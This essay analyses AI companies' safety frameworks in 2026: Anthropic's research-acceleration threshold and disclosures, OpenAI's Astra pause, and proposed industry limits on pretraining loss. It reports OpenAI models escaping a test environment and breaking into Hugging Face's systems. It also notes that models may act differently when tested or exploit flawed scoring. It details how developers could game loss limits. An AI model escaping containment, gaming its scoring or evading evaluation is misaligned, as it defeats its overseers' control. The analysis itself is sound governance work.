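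Painter was also concerned that without a point at which something must happen, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Losing that point is a drawback even if the old threshold was badly placed, because a sharp threshold gives employees, journalists and officials a moment to object.

Anthropic is best judged to have broken a commitment in the ordinary sense, though the text allowed it to change the rule. It made the change before the most demanding response fell due, as the theory of time inconsistency would predict. The rewrite reduced trust in Anthropic among people who followed the subject closely, but nobody else had the power to penalise the company.

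### Clauses about competitors

Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on rivals. The table compares three such clauses.

| Clause | What must happen first | What the company may do | What it must also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
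| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, check that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | End a delay that it began because it was ahead | Explain in its Risk Reports how comparisons with rivals affected its decisions |

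OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the condition that is easiest to observe, since anyone can see whether a rival has released a model, though outsiders would still have to judge whether its safeguards were comparable. By contrast, a company that believes a rival is about to pass a threshold may be relying on rumours about unreleased models. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, which makes an unannounced one easier to criticise later. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

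Google DeepMind had anticipated part of Anthropic's new approach. Its February 2025 revision of the Frontier Safety Framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. The company warned that its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. According to Semafor, the heads of both companies had suggested shortly before Anthropic's rewrite that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators.

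These clauses share a problem in how they measure harm. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and each additional one adds one percentage point. Every developer after the first can truthfully say that its release makes little difference. If four more developers reason this way, the chance rises to 14%, and no developer has a reason to improve unless the others do. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk would not prevent this, because each release adds only a little risk.

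Such a clause would be more useful if it set a limit on the total, or required the company to restore its safeguards once the rival had improved. There is no clear record of a company publicly invoking one of these clauses. Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking one, and OpenAI did not cite its clause when it announced its response to a dangerous model in August 2026.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

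OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the High threshold to have adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold to have them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The evaluations were only days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

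OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. New automated monitors checked models' activity, and staff were expected to pause that activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

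The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI cited both the threshold and an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. However, it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. The threshold led directly to the stricter rules for Astra, but the pause might have happened without it.

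On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model within days. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave access to some organisations, restricted cybersecurity uses to defence, and was opening the more advanced functions in stages. The release came about a month after the pause, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

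This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary threshold can change what a company does during development. OpenAI kept its commitment even though doing so was expensive, and it acted without waiting for proof. It probably helped that cyber capabilities are easier to measure than biological ones. Testers can ask a model to attack a realistic computer system and learn within days whether it succeeds, but they cannot ask a novice to build a biological weapon.

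The case also shows a weakness of such a commitment. OpenAI applied the trigger itself and decided when the safeguards were good enough, after advice from an internal group of safety leaders. It had said that it would involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing, but its leadership kept the final decision. During the episode, OpenAI also announced plans to revise the framework. The company said it needed a broader approach, so the revision might make the framework stricter, but outsiders have reason to compare the old and new conditions closely.

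The two companies' records suggest that the size of the required response strongly affects whether a company keeps its commitment. Anthropic adopted safeguards that were within its means, and OpenAI accepted a delay of weeks. Neither has kept a trigger that would have stopped its most advanced work for years. A few decisions by two companies cannot establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theory that companies keep a promise when doing so harms them less than breaking it.

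### What grades and laws add

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, reported a median score of 18%. Low published grades can embarrass a company into writing clearer rules, but they measure the text and not the company's willingness to follow it. Anthropic replaced its May 2025 policy less than three months after the assessment appeared. A grader could address this by also scoring how hard each policy is to amend and recording which past promises the company kept.

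California's Senate Bill 53 penalises a company that does not follow its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes undisclosed changes risky, but a company can still choose a weaker threshold.

According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. Whistleblower protection may matter more than the deadlines, because employees are often the only people who would know that a company had chosen an easier test.

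The financial penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A $1 million fine would not persuade such a company to accept a long pause. It would matter mainly because it would come with a public finding that the company broke the law.

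The EU has stronger tools. Developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is closer to a legal duty to pause than anything in the two American laws. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so enforcement depends on how willing the Commission is to reject criteria that are too lenient.

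Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document for the Californian and European rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own update procedure. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its broader practices, some of which go beyond the law.

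This separation makes sense because a regulator needs precise statements and a company may want to aim higher than the law requires. But it may leave the most demanding promises in the document that is easiest to change. A regulator could prevent this by requiring each company to list in its legal framework every threshold at which it has publicly promised to pause or add safeguards. A company that later dropped a threshold would have to justify the change to someone with the power to investigate it.

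## One threshold in detail: Anthropic and AI-accelerated research in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research depends on how fast AI is improving and why. That is much harder to test than whether Astra could break into well-protected systems, which OpenAI could find out within weeks. Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that it had not reached this threshold, and told investors in November that it had. In between, METR examined much of the internal data, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most decisions companies have made near their own thresholds.

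### What the threshold measures

The threshold exists because AI systems might speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Other dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons, could then arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

In Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February, Anthropic attached its strictest remaining promises to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which mattered in 2026, is a "dramatic acceleration" that meets three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automated research, rather than extra staff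 or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must be one that could lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

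The speed-up for researchers would have to be larger still, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling algorithmic progress takes a ninefold increase in researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, estimates the initial requirement at 4 to 9 times, and the present one at perhaps 10 times because new ideas become harder to find.

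We therefore cannot tell from productivity figures whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, another METR researcher, estimates from this increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree (Kwa 2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. All of these figures could be right even if AI progress is less than twice as fast as before.

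### How the wording changed

Anthropic revised the policy three times after Version 3.1, and by Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, it had changed the test for dramatic acceleration in two ways. First, progress must now also be twice as fast as a second baseline, which is the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Second, a continued trend must now be "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could".

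Suppose Anthropic expects that a capability index would rise 12 points a year without AI's help, and the index's fastest earlier rise was 15 points a year. To meet the threshold, the index had to rise 24 points a year under the April wording and has to rise 30 under the July wording. A company whose index was rising 27 points a year would have met the April threshold but not the July one.

The second baseline is useful because a recovery from an unusually slow year could otherwise look like dramatic acceleration. It also rests on past results, which are easier to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI. But both changes make the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic made them when its research was already speeding up. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He also predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in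 a way that seemed harmless, AI companies would modify the threshold.

A more important difference from the 2025 bioweapon threshold is how this one treats uncertainty. In 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards unless it could show that a model fell well short of the threshold. The research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been. A plausible link to AI is enough, so uncertainty about what caused an acceleration still favours caution, but uncertainty about the size of the acceleration does not.

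### The August report in public and in private

In February, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report under the new policy that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it, which became the main question six months later.

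In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

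The figures 1.97 and 2 differ by 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public wording accurately described the central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

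### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's broader study covered the 11 weeks from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, but did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

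The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many standard tests into a single score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had used internally but not released. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

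| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analyses under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Treating the interval in the main analysis as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the index was growing at least twice as fast as before. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions used to build the index, which could matter more.

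One such assumption is how much harder the newer tests are than the older ones. Suppose Anthropic's models used to master one new test a year, worth 10 points on the index, and now master two. If the new tests are also worth 10 points each, progress is twice as fast as before. If they are worth 6 points each, it is 1.2 times as fast, and at 14 points each, it is 2.8 times as fast. METR found that most of the alternatives it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data cannot show which is right.

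METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to standard tests less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with other developers' models misleading.

Counting internal models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives Anthropic's own published figures as at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 in a later document, both before METR's 1.9. The internal models also make it much less likely that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old pace, though the public models alone still leave room for that view. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times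 the earlier pace also fitted METR's graph quite well. The exercise was quick and left out some models, but it shows that a doubling is not the only natural reading of the graph.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

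New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

The 80% figure matters because of how Anthropic defines its first baseline. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both Anthropic's historical pace and the pace it would manage today without AI's help. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic would then meet the first requirement but not the second.

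The historical comparison is uncertain too. METR's baseline averages 19 months that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained stretch. If the fastest stretch was 20% faster than METR's average, a doubling on METR's measure would be an increase of only 1.67 times on Anthropic's. Cotra reasonably concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but METR's central figures do not establish this under the July wording.

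The remaining condition, that the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration, looks easier to meet. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. But Cotra points out that AI would have to give researchers more and more help just to maintain the faster pace, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

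#### What Anthropic withheld

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

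That reason is credible, since a description of what speeds up AI research could help speed it up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder now responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but someone who doubts the 80% estimate cannot examine the reasons for it and has to decide whether to trust METR.

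### Three statements in November

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. A company selling shares must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the risks to investors, who can sue if it contains serious errors or omissions.

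In the first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had occurred in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. METR published its findings three days later.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to disclose that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

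Anthropic had given what looks like the opposite answer the day before. In the system card describing Claude Mythos 5.2's tests and risks, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers Anthropic's research as a whole. But the policy uses the same threshold for both. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the research threshold, and some of its strictest requirements apply only to such models. A pace of progress describes a series of models, so the policy does not make clear which model becomes highly capable when Anthropic expects the pace to double.

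### What the trigger required

In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to pause, so meeting the threshold did not in itself require the company to stop anything. The table lists what Version 3.4 does require and how each requirement applied after the November determination.

| Part of the policy | When it applies | What it requires | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
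| Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic meets the threshold | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review | Anthropic was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports |
| Compulsory outside review | A heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model | At least one outside reviewer receives each section, with only legally necessary redactions | METR had reviewed one section of the August report; Anthropic did not count Mythos 5.2 as highly capable |
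| Delay when ahead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Depends on Anthropic's evidence about its rivals |
| Recommendations for the industry | A developer meets the threshold | Protection against the strongest likely attackers and malicious insiders, and a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals | Not binding on Anthropic |

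Most of the work in the first row was already under way or planned as part of Anthropic's public goals, so the determination changed the company's formal obligations very little. The exception would be the delay in the third row, which would apply only if Anthropic found clear evidence that no competitor was close.

On 30 November, Anthropic did more than the table requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The policy allows Anthropic to take such a step in situations the policy does not cover.

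The pause came 20 days after the determination and has a similar purpose, but this doesn't show that the threshold caused it. In September, Amodei had already called on the whole industry to slow down. The pause also doesn't fit this danger well, because AI speeds up research when a developer uses it internally, and a limit on general release does not by itself restrict that use. The pause might even widen the gap between the models Anthropic's researchers use and those outsiders can study.

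A voluntary pause also differs from keeping a conditional promise. Outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and the policy does not specify what must be true before the pause ends. Anthropic could set a condition for ending the pause even though it had no obligation to start it.

### Why the measurement is getting harder

A later METR study suggests the next decision of this kind will be even harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. In its earlier results, the length of task that the best models could complete had been growing exponentially.

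Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve rapidly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but their results were weaker on tasks requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

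Longer tasks take more work to calibrate. If a task takes a skilled person a month, timing ten people on it uses almost a year of skilled work, and the models have changed by the time it is done. Open-ended tasks need human graders, who may disagree. If evaluators use only short, checkable tasks, the best models eventually pass nearly all of them, and the scores can no longer measure further progress.

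These problems could bias Anthropic's trigger in either direction. The policy refers to AI's capabilities as a whole, but METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks. If judgement is improving more slowly, overall progress may be less than twice as fast as before. If the tests are becoming too easy, the index may miss part of the acceleration. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

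Benchmark results also lag behind the research, because they measure models that earlier research produced. By the time an index has risen fast enough for long enough to establish a new trend, the faster research has been going on for months. This delay is a good reason to let a forecast set off the trigger, as Anthropic's policy does, and it is also why outsiders need to know how the company makes its forecasts.

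### Uncertainty, shading or an early warning

Anthropic's conduct between August and November has three plausible explanations. It may have been honestly unsure about a number close to the threshold. It may have slanted its public statements to avoid declaring that it had met the threshold. Or the threshold may have worked as a buffer, prompting Anthropic to act on its expectations before the danger arrived.

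Most of the evidence about the estimates suggests that Anthropic was honestly uncertain. The plausible values lie on both sides of 2, and most of the METR researchers who had seen the private data also leaned against a crossing in July. A company determined to hide an acceleration would have been unwise to give a critical outside evaluator 11 weeks of access to its records.

Anthropic also had less to gain from shading than in the simple model of shading, because the formal response it would have avoided was mild. A declaration could still have hurt the company by alarming regulators or the public shortly before the share sale. But some investors might have welcomed faster progress, so the sale did not clearly give Anthropic a reason to prefer one answer.

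Nothing public shows that Anthropic reported a better number in August than its best estimate. Its private central estimate was below 2, as it told the public. But it did not disclose how close to 2 the estimate was or how plausible it considered a higher figure. This omission favoured the company, and METR discovered it only by reading the private report. A rule requiring Anthropic to publish its central estimate and range would have prevented this without revealing how its research works.

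The case for a successful buffer is weaker. A buffer is useful only if it leaves time to prepare, and METR's central estimate had already reached about 2 by October. The policy had included the wording "observe or expect" since at least April. In July, one of Anthropic's indicators stood at 1.97, and its models were still improving. Unless Anthropic thought that the acceleration would stall or that the indicator was misleading, it is hard to see why, in August, it did not already expect a doubling. It did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly explains this.

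The policy also does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon Anthropic must expect it. A company that sees a 30% chance of a doubling within a year could honestly say either that it expects one or that it does not. This ambiguity would have mattered little under the burden of proof that Anthropic used for biological weapons in 2025, because the company could not have shown in August that it was well short of a factor of 2 and would have had to respond then.

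Anthropic was probably honest about its central estimate, but selective in describing the uncertainty and slow to use the part of the trigger meant to give early warning. Several kinds of evidence could change that judgement.

Anthropic's internal forecasts from July and November, with their dates, would be the most useful. If the company already expected a doubling in July, its August statement was wrong under its own policy. If new results changed the forecasts in the autumn, the later determination was an honest update. An outside reviewer could read the forecasts in confidence and publish only their conclusion. Mowshowitz also endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could get the full report to people with the power to act on it.

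The threshold's drafting history would also help. A reviewer could apply the April and July wordings to the same July data. If the result were the same under both, the revision would be harmless in this case. If the data met only the April wording, it would matter when Anthropic's staff proposed the change and what estimate they had at the time.

Shading would be easier to detect over a longer record. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027 and must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed each threshold. If private estimates turn out to be closer to the threshold than the public wording in successive reports, uncertainty will become a less convincing explanation for the gap. To judge whether the trigger works as a buffer, outsiders would need to compare when Anthropic completed the security work and record-keeping it plans for this threshold with when progress actually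 doubled.

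## Proposed industry-wide limits and how each could be gamed

Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause because its rivals might not pause too. A limit that every leading developer accepted would remove that reason. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training.

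### The proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss and suggested that developers agree on a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

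Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, but he expected further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expected that by then, current methods of checking models' goals would work less well and models would recognise more often when they are being tested.

Publishing the record helped OpenAI's competitors by showing them where the company stood. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit.

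### What loss measures

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for N tokens, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

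If OpenAI uses this standard formula, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a 37% chance, and Pachocki's range corresponds to about 50%. Nobody has shown that anything special happens at 50%. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Loss tracks capability because good prediction requires more than remembering common phrases. Working out what a computer program is for, for example, helps a model predict the program's next line. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

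How soon a limit would matter depends on whether pretraining loss keeps falling at its recent, faster rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take under five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the faster rate, and almost three years at the slower one.

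The faster rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep fall followed by a return to a slower rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the graph's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small set of test text.

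Loss broke from its trend in 2026, while broader capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss scores one prediction at a time, so it would not show whether a model gains much from writing a long answer.

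Even a steady fall in loss is hard to convert into a change in danger. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but about 13% if the floor is 0.30.

### Gains that loss does not show

Kaplan's first objection was that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, most importantly through reinforcement learning. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

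| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

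The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, that version relies mostly on internal tests, so outsiders cannot recompute it. But a few badly chosen tests could not explain a 22-point gap between models with equal loss, and OpenAI's history is consistent with such a gap. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

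The limit would also change what developers work on. Kaplan expects that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path" (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Rewarding a model for its scores can teach it to exploit flaws in the scoring. A limit on loss alone could therefore lead to models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

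Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed limits based on "other measurements" as well. Kaplan's objection therefore defeats a limit on loss alone, but not the whole proposal. The proposal would, however, have to rely heavily on those other measurements, which Pachocki did not name.

### How a developer could raise its loss

A lower loss normally means a better model, so researchers compete to reduce it. Under a limit based on loss, a developer would gain by reporting a higher loss. Kaplan's remaining objection was that choices about training and test format can change the measured loss.

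Companies can make some of these choices without bad intent. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.70 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.70 at Anthropic. They also split text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which gives its models a lower loss per token.

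Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and each model's errors (the −ln p terms) sum to 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.60. A limit of 0.68 would stop only the second company. Defenders of the proposal replied, correctly, that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both companies the same score and prevents a developer from raising its loss by switching to longer tokens.

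Deliberate sabotage is harder to correct. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought a developer could surely raise a model's loss while barely harming the capabilities that matter. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so would be very bad at predicting any word that contains one.

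A developer could evade a limit on test loss by handicapping its model slightly. Suppose the limit bars models with a loss below 0.70, and a developer's model has a true loss of 0.66. The developer could train it to assign one common kind of token, making up 1% of the test, about 1/150 of the probability it otherwise would. Each of those tokens would add about 5 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.05, to 0.71. The model would then meet the limit, and the developer could undo the handicap in a later stage of training.

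A developer could also make the model less confident. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 80% instead of 90%, its error on that token doubles, but the token is still its first choice. An outside tester could detect this by rescaling the model's probabilities before scoring them, but rescaling would not remove the handicap on particular tokens.

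The simplest trick may be to redefine pretraining. A developer could leave most computer code out of the first stage, measure a high loss on code, and then add the code in a stage with a different name. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify which stages count and let a tester measure the model after each one.

Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought loss was still harder to game than most plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues similarly think it is less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing safety case. On an ordinary capability evaluation, a developer's staff can choose a weaker prompt and honestly call it a judgement call. To game loss, they would have to train the model to fail on particular tokens, which has no innocent purpose, so they would know they were cheating. In the shading model, this corresponds to a larger k. Loss is therefore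 a fairly good measure for a developer that is biased but unwilling to cheat, but a poor one if the developer is willing to cheat and does its own measuring.

### What happens while everyone waits

Stein-Perlman's broader objection applies to any limit on how capable a finished model may be. Developers could keep improving their methods while the limit was in force. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after a year at the limit a developer could do with its existing chips what once took three times as many. Capabilities would jump when the limit ended, or when a country outside the agreement stole the methods.

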